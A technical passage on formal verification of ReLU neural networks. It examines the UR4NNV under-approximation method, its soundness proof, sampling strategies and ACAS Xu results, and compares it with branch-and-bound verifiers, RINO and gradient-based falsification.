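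If a neuron has the same state whichever way the verifier splits another neuron, its state is fixed for the whole problem. Davis, Zhou and colleagues used this in Marabou but left it out of α,β-CROWN, considering it unsound there because bounds can get looser after a split. That seems too cautious, since a looser bound is still valid, and Davis and Wu prove that combining the two cases is sound whenever the bounds are sound.

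A verifier can also reuse conflicts from one problem in another. If a combination of states is impossible for a large input region, it is impossible for every smaller region inside it. Elsaleh and colleagues use this when they search for the largest safe perturbation of a digit image, which means verifying many regions around the same point. Reusing conflicts from larger regions cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. They also tested reuse in a scheme that halves the input box after a timeout, where it cut the time from 84 to 44 seconds on 491 problems from a spacecraft docking controller. The stored conflicts had an effect only 1.7 times per problem on average, so either closing a few branches early avoided searching large parts of the tree, or some of the gain has another source.

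### What stays undecided

A complete branch-and-bound verifier can prove either that a property holds or that it is violated, and most of the problems it leaves undecided time out. Davis and Wu's results for Marabou, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem, show this.

| Benchmark | Lookahead facts | Holds | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | no | 99 | 24 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | yes | 124 | 24 | 15 |
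| MNIST | no | 102 | 27 | 122 |
| MNIST | yes | 137 | 29 | 85 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | no | 242 | 596 | 238 |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | yes | 266 | 575 | 235 |

Nearly all the cases that no longer timed out ended in proofs. On the text classifiers, the verifier found 21 fewer violations, which Davis and Wu attribute to a change in search order.

If the search times out, the largest upper bound among the open and closed cases is still a sound upper bound for the whole problem, and it is often tighter than the root bound. *Beta-CROWN* stops the search early to use the method as an incomplete verifier. For property A, stopping after node 3 would not tighten the bound, since one open case still has an upper bound of 3.

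Rounding and programming errors are also possible. Bunel and colleagues constructed a set of problems in which every property holds, and Reluplex returned "violated" for several of them. Step 3 catches a wrong "violated" but not a wrong "holds".

Some problems that time out have violations that a different search would find. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It proved 364 properties, found 7 violations and left 129 problems undecided. Oliva, a branch-and-bound tool that orders its cases to reach violations early, proved only 284 properties but found 44 violations. At least 37 of the problems that α,β-CROWN left undecided therefore have a real counterexample. An attack before the search can find many such violations. In Davis and Wu's tests on image classifiers, α,β-CROWN found every violation it reported with such an attack, before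 splitting any neurons.

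## Inner sets: following one branch of the network

Branch and bound finds violations as a by-product of trying to prove that there are none. An inner set is a more direct way to show a violation. Let $U$ be a set of outputs that the network really produces on $X$. Then

$$U \subseteq R(X) \ \text{ and } \ U \not\subseteq Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(X) \not\subseteq Y,$$

so the property is violated as soon as one point of $U$ lies outside $Y$. If all of $U$ lies inside $Y$, the verdict is "unknown", however large $U$ is, because the network may have bad outputs that $U$ leaves out. A method that checks inner sets is therefore sound for "violated" and can never justify "holds". In the small network, every inner set for $y$ lies within $[0,2]$. Any of them that reaches above 1.5 refutes property B, and none of them can settle property A.

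Running the network once gives the smallest inner set, a single output, so ordinary testing is a special case of under-approximation. If the network has one output number, two runs with different results give an infinite inner set. For example, suppose two inputs in the square give $y = 0$ and $y = 2$. Because the network is continuous, its output takes every value between 0 and 2 on the line segment joining the two inputs.

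This trick fails with two or more outputs. Let a single input $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, and let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ form an L, with one arm from the origin to $(1,0)$ and the other from the origin to $(0,1)$. The two ends of the L are actual outputs, but the point halfway between them, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, never occurs. Filling in the space between actual outputs is safe if they all come from one linear region, where the network is affine, which is why we follow a single branch.

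### Passing an inner set through the layers

Suppose that every vector in $U$ occurs at a given layer, and let $f$ be the function that the next layer computes. Then every vector in $f(U)$, and therefore in any subset of $f(U)$, occurs at the next layer. A method can repeat this argument up to the output, and it may discard points at every step as long as it never adds any. A method that computes outer sets may add points but must never discard any. The two kinds of step can't be combined, because applying a triangle relaxation to an inner set generally produces neither an inner set nor an outer set.

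Program logics use the same two inclusions. In Hoare's logic, the triple $\{P\}\,c\,\{Q\}$ means that $Q$ contains every state in which the program $c$ can end after starting in $P$, so $Q$ is an outer set. O'Hearn (2020), in *Incorrectness logic*, reversed the inclusion, so that $[P]\,c\,[Q]$ means that $c$ can reach every state in $Q$ from some state in $P$. De Vries and Koutavas had studied an equivalent triple in 2011. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, set out the rules. One derives $[P]\,c_1;c_2\,[Q]$ from $[P]\,c_1\,[R]$ and $[R]\,c_2\,[Q]$, by the same argument as for layers. Another lets an analysis drop whole paths of the program and still report only real bugs. But the analysis must track everything that happens along the paths it keeps, whereas a correctness proof may forget details but must cover every path. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in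 Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, turned the logic into a bug-finding method for large programs, and *Mizzle* (2026) extends it to concurrent programs with a proof of completeness.

### One epoch of UR4NNV

UR4NNV, a verifier by Liang and colleagues, follows one randomly chosen path through a ReLU network. Each run from input to output is called an *epoch* and produces one inner polytope. The program stores the polytope as an $M \times D$ matrix $V$, where each row is a vertex and each column corresponds to one neuron of the current layer.

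The affine step replaces each row $v$ by $Wv + b$, which is exact.

All the approximation happens at the ReLUs, in what the paper calls Algorithm 1. Applying ReLU to a vector is the same as applying it to one coordinate after another, so the algorithm works through the columns in turn. For column $d$ it does the following:

1. *Test the signs.* If no entry in the column is negative, leave the column alone. If every entry is negative, set the column to zero. Both cases are exact, and the algorithm goes on to the next column.
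2. *Sort the vertices.* If the signs are mixed, put the vertices with $z_d \ge 0$ in a positive group and those with $z_d < 0$ in a negative group. Make a copy of each negative vertex with coordinate $d$ set to zero, which is its projection onto the plane $z_d = 0$.
3. *Choose a side at random.*
4. *Find the crossing points.* Take each vertex on the side not chosen, join it by a segment to every vertex on the chosen side, and record where each segment crosses the plane $z_d = 0$.
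5. *Pick one crossing point for each of these vertices.* The first pick is random. After that, take the candidate farthest from the points already picked.
6. *Build the new matrix.* On the positive side, it consists of the positive vertices and the crossing points that replace the negative ones. On the negative side, it consists of the projections of the negative vertices and the crossing points that replace the positive ones.

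A negative vertex $s$ and a positive vertex $t$ give the crossing point

$$p = \frac{t_d\, s - s_d\, t}{t_d - s_d}.$$

Both weights, $t_d/(t_d - s_d)$ and $-s_d/(t_d - s_d)$, are non-negative and they add up to 1, so $p$ lies on the segment.

In step 5, the paper's listing uses the distance from all the points picked so far, while its text uses the distance from the previous point. These can give different polytopes when there are more than two vertices to replace, but both versions are sound.

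Liang and colleagues warn against always choosing the positive side. The projection flattens the other side, usually leaving it with fewer dimensions, but later layers may flatten the positive side as well. Keeping both sides would bring back the doubling of pieces that makes the exact method slow.

### The small network, side by side

The first affine layer sends the corners $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ of the input square to $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$ and $(-2,0)$. The first column of the matrix is therefore $2, 0, 0, -2$. Zeros count as positive, so only $(-2,0)$ is in the negative group.

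If the algorithm chooses the positive side, it keeps the three vertices other than $(-2,0)$. The segments from $(-2,0)$ to them cross the plane $z_1 = 0$ at $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$. The polytope is the same whichever of these points it picks, because the three vertices it keeps span the right half of the diamond. If it chooses the negative side, $(-2,0)$ projects to $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ moves to $(0,0)$, and the two vertices on the plane stay where they are. This leaves the segment from $(0,-2)$ to $(0,2)$.

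The second column then gives four possible results:

| Side for $z_1$ | Side for $z_2$ | Vertices of the inner set | Largest $y$ | Property B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and usually $(0,0)$ | 2 | violated |
| positive | negative | $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ | 2 | violated |
| negative | positive | $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$ | 2 | violated |
| negative | negative | $(0,0)$ | 0 | unknown |

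If both choices are fair coin tosses, one epoch refutes property B with probability ¾. If both choices select the negative side, only the output $y = 0$ is left and the epoch is inconclusive, so UR4NNV runs many epochs.

The first row depends on which point the algorithm picks in step 5. The vertex $(0,-2)$ has to move to the plane $z_2 = 0$, and its segments to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ cross that plane at $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$. If the algorithm picks $(0,0)$, the inner set is the whole triangle of area 2, which contains every output of the two ReLUs. If it picks $(2,0)$ and did not already pick $(0,0)$ for the first neuron, which happens with probability ⅓, only the segment from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$ remains, and its area is zero. The refutation still works because $y = 2$ everywhere on that segment.

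### What each replacement loses

With $p$ positive and $n$ negative vertices, $pn$ segments join a positive vertex to a negative one, and each crosses the plane. Describing the positive half of the polytope exactly requires every vertex of the cross-section where the polytope meets the plane. Algorithm 1 keeps only $n$ of the crossing points when it follows the positive side, or $p$ when it follows the negative side, so it loses any part of that half outside the convex hull of the points it keeps.

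For example, suppose the algorithm cuts the square with corners $(\pm1, \pm1)$ at $z_1 = 0$ and keeps the positive side. The exact result is a rectangle of area 2. The vertex $(-1,1)$ can move to $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$, and the vertex $(-1,-1)$ can move to $(0,0)$ or $(0,-1)$.

- If the first pick is $(0,1)$, the farthest candidate for the second vertex is $(0,-1)$, and the algorithm keeps the whole rectangle.
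- If the first pick is $(0,0)$, the second is again $(0,-1)$. The algorithm loses the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which has area ½, a quarter of the rectangle.
- Without the farthest-point rule, both vertices could move to $(0,0)$, and the algorithm would lose half of the rectangle.

Losing a quarter of the rectangle can remove the part that contains a violation. On the full rectangle, $z_2 - z_1$ reaches 1 at the corner $(0,1)$, but in the second case it never exceeds 0 on the part that is left. The epoch would therefore miss a violation that depends on this quantity being large. Later layers cannot recover the lost corner. An optional refinement makes the picks several times and keeps the most widely spread set.

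The sign test can also cause an unnecessary loss. Suppose a polytope lies below the plane and touches it at a single vertex. ReLU is affine there, so setting the column to zero would be exact. But the test requires every entry to be strictly negative, so the algorithm treats the signs as mixed and chooses a side. If it chooses the positive side, it moves every other vertex to the touching one, which shrinks the polytope to a point. Changing "negative" to "negative or zero" in the test would prevent this. Exact zeros are probably rare with trained weights.

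### Vertex count and cost

The positive side gives $p$ old vertices and $n$ replacements, and the negative side gives $n$ projections and $p$ replacements. Either way there are at most $p + n = M$ vertices, so the matrix never gains rows. An ACAS Xu input box has 32 corners, so an epoch has at most 32 vertices after all 300 ReLUs. Exact star analysis of one such network can end with more than 10,000 stars.

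The number of crossing points in one column is $pn$, which is at most $(M/2)^2$. For $D$ columns this gives the $O(DM^2)$ that Liang and colleagues state. A layer with 50 neurons needs at most $50 \times 16 \times 16 = 12{,}800$ crossing points when $M = 32$. This counts each crossing point as one step, but each has $D$ coordinates to compute, so the number of arithmetic operations is closer to $D^2M^2$, which is still tiny for ACAS Xu. They also give the space as $O(1)$, which is right for the growth in the number of vertices, but the temporary lists of crossing points hold up to $M^2/4$ entries.

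The bound is of little use if $M$ is huge at the start. A digit image with 784 free pixels would need a matrix with $2^{784}$ rows. Any polytope inside $X$ is a valid starting point for an inner set, so one could begin with a simplex of 785 points, or with far fewer points, but this would ignore most of the input region.

### Why the result is an inner set

Theorem 1 of the paper states that Algorithm 1, applied to a polytope $P$, returns a polytope inside $\mathrm{ReLU}(P)$. The proof handles one coordinate $d$ at a time. Let $P^+$ be the part of $P$ with $z_d \ge 0$, and let $P^-$ be the projection of the rest onto the hyperplane $z_d = 0$. Applying ReLU to coordinate $d$ turns $P$ into the union of $P^+$ and $P^-$.

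Suppose first that the algorithm chooses the positive side. The vertices it keeps belong to $P$ and have $z_d \ge 0$, so they are in $P^+$. Each replacement lies on a segment between two points of $P$, and $P$ is convex, so the replacement is in $P$. It also lies on the plane, so it is in $P^+$. Since $P^+$ is convex, it contains the polytope that these points span.

On the negative side, the projected vertices are in $P^-$ by definition. The crossing points belong to $P$ and lie on the plane, so they belong to both parts and the projection leaves them unchanged. They are therefore in $P^-$ as well. The set $P^-$ is convex because it is the projection of a convex set, so it contains the new polytope.

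In both cases the new polytope is an inner set for coordinate $d$, and the argument about layers extends this to all coordinates. The printed proof mislabels the vertex groups in its second case by repeating the first case's labels, but the reasoning holds with the labels from the algorithm. The proof depends on the algorithm following only one side. In the L-shaped example, a polytope with vertices from both arms would contain points that never occur.

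### From a bad vertex to a bad input

When an epoch takes the positive side of a neuron, that neuron is on or exactly at zero for every point the epoch keeps. On the negative side, the neuron is off or exactly at zero. If the sign test shows that the signs are not mixed, the neuron's state is already fixed. By the end of the epoch every neuron's state is fixed, so all the outputs in its inner set come from one linear region, including its boundary.

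The algorithm could therefore store an input with each vertex. At the start, each vertex is its own input. The affine step and the projection leave the stored input unchanged. When a vertex moves to a crossing point, the algorithm combines the inputs of $s$ and $t$ with the same two weights it uses to combine $s$ and $t$. The combined input produces exactly the crossing point, because the part of the network computed so far is affine on the polytope of stored inputs.

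In the small network, the vertex $(2,0)$ comes from the input $(1,1)$. Choosing the positive side for both neurons leaves this vertex unchanged, so the epoch ends with $y = 2$ and the stored input $(1,1)$. Running the network on $(1,1)$ gives 2, which confirms that the network violates property B. The branch with $z_1$ on the negative side and $z_2$ on the positive side gives a different counterexample, $(1,-1)$.

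Liang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 returns only the matrix of output vertices, so when it reports a violation, it gives no input that anyone could check. Storing the inputs would add only five columns to the matrix for ACAS Xu. Running the network on the stored inputs would also expose rounding errors, since hundreds of floating-point steps can move a computed vertex slightly outside the reachable set.

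For a property like B, whose allowed outputs form a half-space, the inner polytope leaves $Y$ exactly when one of its vertices does. An epoch is then equivalent to running the network on at most $M$ well-chosen inputs. When several inequalities define the bad region, as in ACAS Xu property 3, the polytope may cross that region without having a vertex in it, so checking only the vertices can miss a violation. A linear program can search for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that combine the vertices into a bad output. Applying the same weights to the stored inputs gives the counterexample.

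A single linear program can search all the inputs that share an on/off pattern, so it can also recover everything that the replacements lost within that region. Vincent and Schwager obtain the affine function for the pattern by setting the rows of the off neurons to zero and then multiplying the weight matrices. Each neuron contributes one inequality. For ACAS Xu, the program has five variables and 300 inequalities besides the input box. The vertices would still help find the pattern, because most patterns match no input, but an epoch's pattern always fits the inputs behind its own vertices.

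### Earlier inner approximations

UR4NNV claims in its abstract to use under-approximation reachability analysis to verify neural networks "for the first time". In its introduction and conclusion, it omits the word "reachability" and claims the first use of under-approximation in the field. This broader claim is wrong, and the one in the abstract needs qualifying.

Methods that follow one branch to a concrete input go back at least to 2018. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a ReLU network into a program in which every neuron is an "if/else" statement. It follows the path that a given image takes, lets one or two pixels vary, and uses a constraint solver to find values that keep the same path but change the label. For an image of a 3, the solver found that turning one pixel black changes the label to 8. Among the 741 pairs of the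 39 most influential pixels, it found 93 successful attacks. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) keeps the on/off states of all earlier layers, reverses the state of one neuron, and solves a linear program for an input that produces this pattern. It aimed to generate tests that cover more neurons, but reversing a neuron's state in this way is close to choosing the other side in UR4NNV. Both methods return single inputs, whose outputs are inner sets of one point.

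Vincent and Schwager's 2020 method goes further by enumerating the network's linear regions. The regions it has covered at any moment give an exact part of the reachable set, which is an inner set. On ACAS Xu, it found unsafe inputs many times faster than the exact method they compared it with, but took about twice as long as that method to prove that there were none.

*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses inner sets to help with proofs. It verifies networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, where the best straight lines around the curve depend on the range of the neuron's input. The outer range that verifiers compute may be much too wide, so *DualApp* also computes an inner range, by running the network on samples or by following gradients. It uses the outer range to keep the lines valid and the inner range to set where they should fit most closely. *DualApp*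 used under-approximation in neural network verification more than a year before UR4NNV, but to tighten outer sets rather than to refute properties.

The clearest precedent is the work of Goubault and Putot (2022), in *RINO*, who compute inner sets and use them to refute a safety property. Liang and colleagues do not cite it. Its construction uses slopes where UR4NNV uses vertices. Let $f$ be a differentiable function with one output on a box with center $c$ and half-widths $r_i$. Suppose that the absolute value of its slope in direction $i$ always lies between $m_i$ and $M_i$. Then

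$$\Big[f(c) - \sum_i m_i r_i,\; f(c) + \sum_i m_i r_i\Big] \;\subseteq\; f(X) \;\subseteq\; \Big[f(c) - \sum_i M_i r_i,\; f(c) + \sum_i M_i r_i\Big].$$

The outer interval holds because $f$ cannot change faster than its largest slopes allow. For the inner interval, moving every input with $m_i > 0$ from the center to the end of its interval in the direction that increases $f$ raises $f$ by at least $\sum_i m_i r_i$. Moving these inputs the other way lowers $f$ by at least the same sum, and by continuity $f$ takes every value in between. Goubault and Putot bound the slopes with zonotopes, so an outer set for the derivative gives an inner set for the function.

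For $f(x) = \tanh x$ on $[-0.5,\, 0.5]$, the slope lies between 0.786 and 1. The inner interval is $[-0.393,\, 0.393]$, the outer one is $[-0.5,\, 0.5]$, and the true range is $[-0.462,\, 0.462]$. If a property requires $f(x) \le 0.35$, the inner interval refutes it. A limit of 0.45 is also violated, but neither interval is enough to prove it.

Inner intervals for separate outputs do not combine into an inner set for all the outputs together. In the small network, for example, the box $[0,2] \times [0,2]$ contains the pair $(2,2)$, which the network cannot output. Goubault and Putot therefore compute *robust* ranges, which contain only values that can be reached by adjusting some of the inputs, whatever values the remaining inputs take. The terms $M_ir_i$ of the remaining inputs now shrink the inner interval, and if they outweigh the terms of the other inputs, the interval is empty.

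Goubault and Putot applied the method to physical systems controlled by neural networks. In one example with two state variables and a sigmoid network, the first variable must never exceed 1. The inner set crossed that limit, which proved that the system violates the property. The outer set also crossed it, but that alone would have proved nothing. Simulated runs filled nearly the whole outer range, so ordinary testing would very likely have found the violation. At the end of the run, the inner interval for the first variable was about a quarter as wide as the outer one, and the inner interval for the second was empty. When a network with tanh activations controlled the system, both inner intervals were empty.

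The tool handles only differentiable activation functions. Goubault and Putot leave ReLU to future work and expect less precise results for it, as the small network illustrates. On the full input square, the slope of $y$ is zero wherever both neurons are off, so every $m_i$ is zero and the inner interval shrinks to the single value at the center, $y = 0$. On the box $[\tfrac14,\tfrac34] \times [-\tfrac14,\tfrac14]$, where both neurons stay on, the slopes are constant and the formula gives the exact range $[\tfrac12,\tfrac32]$. The slope method also works best on a ReLU network inside one linear region, but it cannot find such a region.

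UR4NNV carries a polytope with a fixed number of vertices through a ReLU network, choosing which branch to follow along the way. None of the earlier methods does this, so UR4NNV's claim to be first is correct in that respect.

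## Repeating the branch search to find violations

An epoch of UR4NNV follows one branch and misses any violation that lies only on others. Liang and colleagues therefore run many epochs, each with fresh random choices:

1. Carry the input polytope through all the layers with Algorithm 1, which gives one inner polytope.
2. If part of this polytope lies outside $Y$, return "violated" and stop.
3. Otherwise start another epoch, until the number of epochs or the running time reaches its limit.
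4. Run the network on a batch of random inputs from $X$. If any output lies outside $Y$, return "violated".

If step 4 also finds nothing, UR4NNV reports that the property holds with a "confidence level", which is weaker than the verdict "holds".

The order of the steps is a little odd. Running the network on random inputs takes much less computation than an epoch, so doing step 4 first would settle the easy problems almost at once.

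The epochs are independent, so many processors can run them at the same time. But no epoch uses results from earlier ones. Two epochs may follow the same branch, and the program cannot determine whether it has covered every branch.

### How many epochs a violation takes

If a single epoch finds a violation with probability $p$, the expected number of epochs until the first violation is $1/p$, and the probability that $K$ epochs all fail is $(1-p)^K$. In the small network, an epoch with fair coin tosses refutes property B with probability ¾, so the probability that five epochs all fail is about one in a thousand.

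In a deep network, the probability $p$ that an epoch finds a violation can be tiny. Suppose an epoch has to choose a side at 20 neurons, and only one of the $2^{20}$ combinations reveals the violation. With fair coin tosses, the search takes 1,048,576 epochs on average. There is a 37% chance that it finds nothing in that many epochs, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 3.1 million.

In Liang and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu, the program typically completed about eight epochs per second. At that rate, a million epochs take 36 hours. One minute allows about 480 epochs, which gives an even chance of success only if $p$ is at least 1 in 700, roughly the chance that nine coin tosses all go the right way.

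However, $p$ depends on the number of tosses and not directly on the size of the bad region, which can be a great advantage over random testing. Consider the network

$$f(x) = 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.02)$$

on the interval $[-1,1]$. It is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike between 0 and 0.02, which reaches a height of 1 at $x = 0.01$. Let the property require $f(x) \le 0.5$. Only inputs between 0.005 and 0.015 violate it, so a random input finds the violation with probability 1 in 200.

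An epoch finds the violation with probability ⅜. The toss for the first neuron must select the positive side, which leaves the inputs $[0,1]$. If the second toss selects the negative side, $[0,0.01]$ remains, with the tip of the spike at one end. If the second toss selects the positive side, $[0.01,1]$ remains, and the third toss must select the negative side to keep the tip. Making the spike a million times narrower would reduce the chance for a random input to 1 in 200 million, but the chance for an epoch would still be ⅜.

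The opposite can also happen. If each of 20 neurons cuts off only a small part of the input region, most random inputs land in the large part that remains, but an epoch needs 20 correct tosses to reach it.

### Choosing the order and the side

Liang and colleagues propose several strategies to improve the odds of finding a violation. Two of them change the order in which Algorithm 1 processes the neurons of a layer. *Random first* shuffles the neurons, and *largest first* starts with those that have the largest positive values, to keep the polytope large. The order matters because the ReLU steps in Algorithm 1 are not exact, and each replacement changes the vertices that later steps use.

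Two other strategies change how the algorithm chooses a side. The *top polytope* strategy always takes the positive side. The *complete top polytope* strategy first projects the negative vertices onto the plane $z_d = 0$ and tests whether they all lie inside the current polytope. If they do, the positive side already contains the flattened negative side, so there is no reason to follow the negative side. Otherwise, the algorithm tosses a coin as before.

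In the small network, the negative vertex $(-2,0)$ projects to the origin, which lies inside the diamond. The same happens at the second neuron. Both strategies therefore take the positive side twice and refute property B in every epoch instead of in three out of four.

On the spike, always taking the positive side leads to the inputs $[0.02,1]$, whatever the order of the neurons. Since $f is zero there, no number of epochs will find the violation. The containment test fails at each of these neurons, so the complete strategy keeps choosing sides by coin toss and still finds the violation with probability ⅜. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the top polytope strategy gives up completeness for speed.

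Without coin tosses, the epochs differ only in the order of the neurons and the choice of replacement points. A random order can still lead to different branches. If two neurons are never on together, the one that comes first stays on, and the other is then off for the whole remaining polytope.

To compare the strategies, Liang and colleagues chose ten problems that UR4NNV had already refuted and ran each strategy 20 times on each problem. The table gives the number of runs that found a violation. "Plain" is Algorithm 1 without any of these strategies, "top" is the top polytope strategy, and "test" is the version with the containment test.

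| Property and network | Plain | Random first, top | Random first, test | Largest first, top | Largest first, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, $N_{2,1}$ | 0 | 14 | 2 | 20 | 17 |
| 2, $N_{2,3}$ | 0 | 19 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, $N_{3,5}$ | 0 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, $N_{3,7}$ | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, $N_{4,3}$ | 14 | 20 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| 2, $N_{5,4}$ | 20 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, $N_{5,9}$ | 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
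| 3, $N_{1,7}$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4, $N_{1,9}$ | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 8, $N_{2,9}$ | 11 | 20 | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Total of 200 | 85 | 181 | 128 | 79 | 79 |

Random order with the top polytope is clearly the best combination, and Liang and colleagues recommend it. Largest first does slightly worse overall than the plain algorithm, although it is the best choice for $N_{2,1}$. Its results are mostly all or nothing, probably because its epochs are so similar that repeating them adds little.

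$N_{5,4}$ shows the risk of always taking the positive side. The plain algorithm refuted the property in every run, after 32 epochs on average, while the top polytope strategy succeeded in only 8 of 20 runs. The easiest violations to reach in this network presumably lie on the negative side of some neuron.

The containment test takes too long to be worthwhile in most of these cases. On $N_{3,5}$, random order averaged 32 epochs in 41 seconds with the test and 44 epochs in 6 seconds without it. Each epoch took about nine times as long with the test.

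The test used only problems that UR4NNV could solve, so the success rates are higher than they would be for violated properties in general. Some mean times, such as 71 and 85 seconds, exceed the main experiment's one-minute limit, so either this test had a different limit or the program did not strictly enforce the limit.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

The main experiment has 44 problems: property 2 on 36 networks, properties 3 and 4 on three networks each, and properties 7 and 8 on one each. Liang and colleagues ran UR4NNV 20 times on each problem, for up to one minute per run, and counted a problem as refuted if at least one run found a violation. Reluplex and the exact star analysis in NNV had a limit of 12 hours per problem. All the tools ran on a 16-core machine.

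The table gives the number of problems decided and the total time in seconds for each property.

| Method | Decided | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Property 7 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR4NNV | 39 | 1,027 | 0.13 | 0.14 | timeout | 5.8 |
| Marabou | 44 | 43,892 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 4,847 | 3,761 |
| Reluplex | 41 | 194,478 | 11.6 | 12.4 | timeout | timeout |
| Exact stars | 38 | 403,472 | 38,537 | 40,061 | 13,244 | 11,350 |

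Zonotopes, DeepPoly and approximate stars, as mentioned earlier, decided none of the 44 problems.

UR4NNV refuted property 2 on 32 of the 35 networks that violate it, and properties 3 and 4 on all three networks that violate each. In the strategy tests on $N_{1,7}$ and $N_{1,9}$, it needed one epoch every time. It failed on property 7, whose input region leaves both angles free and covers almost the full range of distances and speeds, so many neurons are unstable.

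UR4NNV is probably most useful as a first step before a complete verifier. Liang and colleagues tested this by passing on only the problems that UR4NNV had left undecided:

| Second method | Decided alone | Seconds alone | Decided after UR4NNV | Seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 44 | 52,515 | 44 | 10,861 |
| Reluplex | 41 | 280,901 | 42 | 65,946 |
| Exact stars | 38 | 506,664 | 40 | 59,212 |
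| Zonotopes | 0 | 1.4 | 39 | 1,140 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 4.5 | 39 | 1,143 |
| Approximate stars | 0 | 798 | 39 | 1,936 |

With Marabou, the total time fell from nearly 15 hours to three, and the same problems were decided. The total time fell by 77% with Reluplex and by 88% with exact stars. With the over-approximation methods, UR4NNV produced all 39 verdicts.

The count of 40 for exact stars looks too low. UR4NNV's undecided problems include property 7 and the one network on which property 2 holds. Exact stars alone decided both, so the combination should decide at least 41 problems.

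### What the comparison leaves out

UR4NNV decided 39 of the properties and the outer-set methods decided none, but this difference is due more to the choice of problems than to the methods. All but one of the properties are violated, and an outer set computed without splitting can rarely show a violation. If 43 of the properties had held instead, UR4NNV could have decided at most one.

The comparison with complete solvers is more informative, but it counts the 39 refutations over up to 20 runs per problem while listing average times for a single run. One pass over all 44 problems took about 1,100 seconds, which makes UR4NNV about 48 times faster than Marabou. All 20 runs would take about 22,000 seconds, which is still 2.4 times faster. A user could stop after the first successful run, so the fair figure is somewhere in between.

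A more serious omission is that Liang and colleagues did not compare UR4NNV with other methods for finding violations. Plain random sampling would have been an obvious baseline. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so running it on ten million inputs takes about 130 billion multiplications, which a 16-core machine can do in seconds. In a minute, UR4NNV completes about 480 epochs with at most 32 vertices each, or roughly 15,000 output points. These points are better chosen than random ones, but the experiment does not show whether that makes up for having many hundreds of times fewer of them.

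UR4NNV also samples random inputs in step 4, and the reported results do not separate the violations found this way from those found by the epochs. On ACAS Xu, directed sampling without gradients has found all the violations that verifiers report, so a much simpler program would quite possibly have matched the 39.

### Gradient attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, improves a single input step by step. As Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe it, the attack starts at a random point in the allowed region and repeats

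$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big).$$

The function $L$ measures how close the network is to a violation, and for a classifier it is usually the training loss. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_X$ moves any point outside $X$ to the nearest point in $X$.

For property B we can take $L = y$. At the input $(0.2,\,0.1)$ both neurons are on and the gradient is $(2,0)$. Steps of 0.5 lead to $(0.7,\,0.1)$ and then to $(1,\,0.1)$, a counterexample with $y = 2$. If the attack starts where both neurons are off, the gradient is zero and the input never moves. Both neurons are off in a quarter of the input square, so one start succeeds with probability ¾, the same as one epoch with fair tosses.

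Restarting from another point solves this problem in the small network, but it helps much less on the spike. The gradient there is zero on 99% of the input interval, and a long step from a point on the spike can jump over the tip.

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that gradient attacks miss violations in practice because they can get stuck at a local optimum and because a network's gradients can point in unhelpful directions. Even a very large number of steps and restarts cannot cover a continuous space with hundreds of dimensions.

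PGD was built for robustness, where a violation means a change of label. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, extend it to general safety properties by changing the network. Their tool, DNNF, first writes the violation as a list of alternative cases, each described by linear inequalities $a_i^\top v \le b_i$, where $v$ contains the network's outputs and inputs. For each case it builds a new network with three parts:

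- a layer that maps the unit cube onto the original input box
- the original network, with its inputs also passed along to the end
- two more layers that compute $s = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i^\top v - b_i)$ and compare it with 0

The sum $s$ is zero exactly when all the inequalities hold, which means the input is a counterexample. The new network has two output classes, one for $s > 0$ and one for $s = 0$, so any attack that can change a label can search for a violation of the original property.

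For ACAS Xu property 3, each of the four terms in $s$ is the amount by which the "clear of conflict" score exceeds one of the other scores. Property 7 forbids advising either strong turn, so it becomes two problems. Shriver and colleagues' own example is DroNet, a network that uses 200-by-200-pixel images to steer a small drone. The property requires a steering angle of at most 5 degrees in either direction whenever the predicted probability of collision is at most 0.1. It also becomes two problems, one for steering too far left and one for steering too far right.

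The ACAS Xu properties would therefore not have prevented a comparison between UR4NNV and gradient attacks. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF for a different purpose. It trains a network to imitate a physical system and then runs PGD and several other attacks on that network. A counterexample found this way still has to be checked on the real system, because the imitation may be inaccurate.

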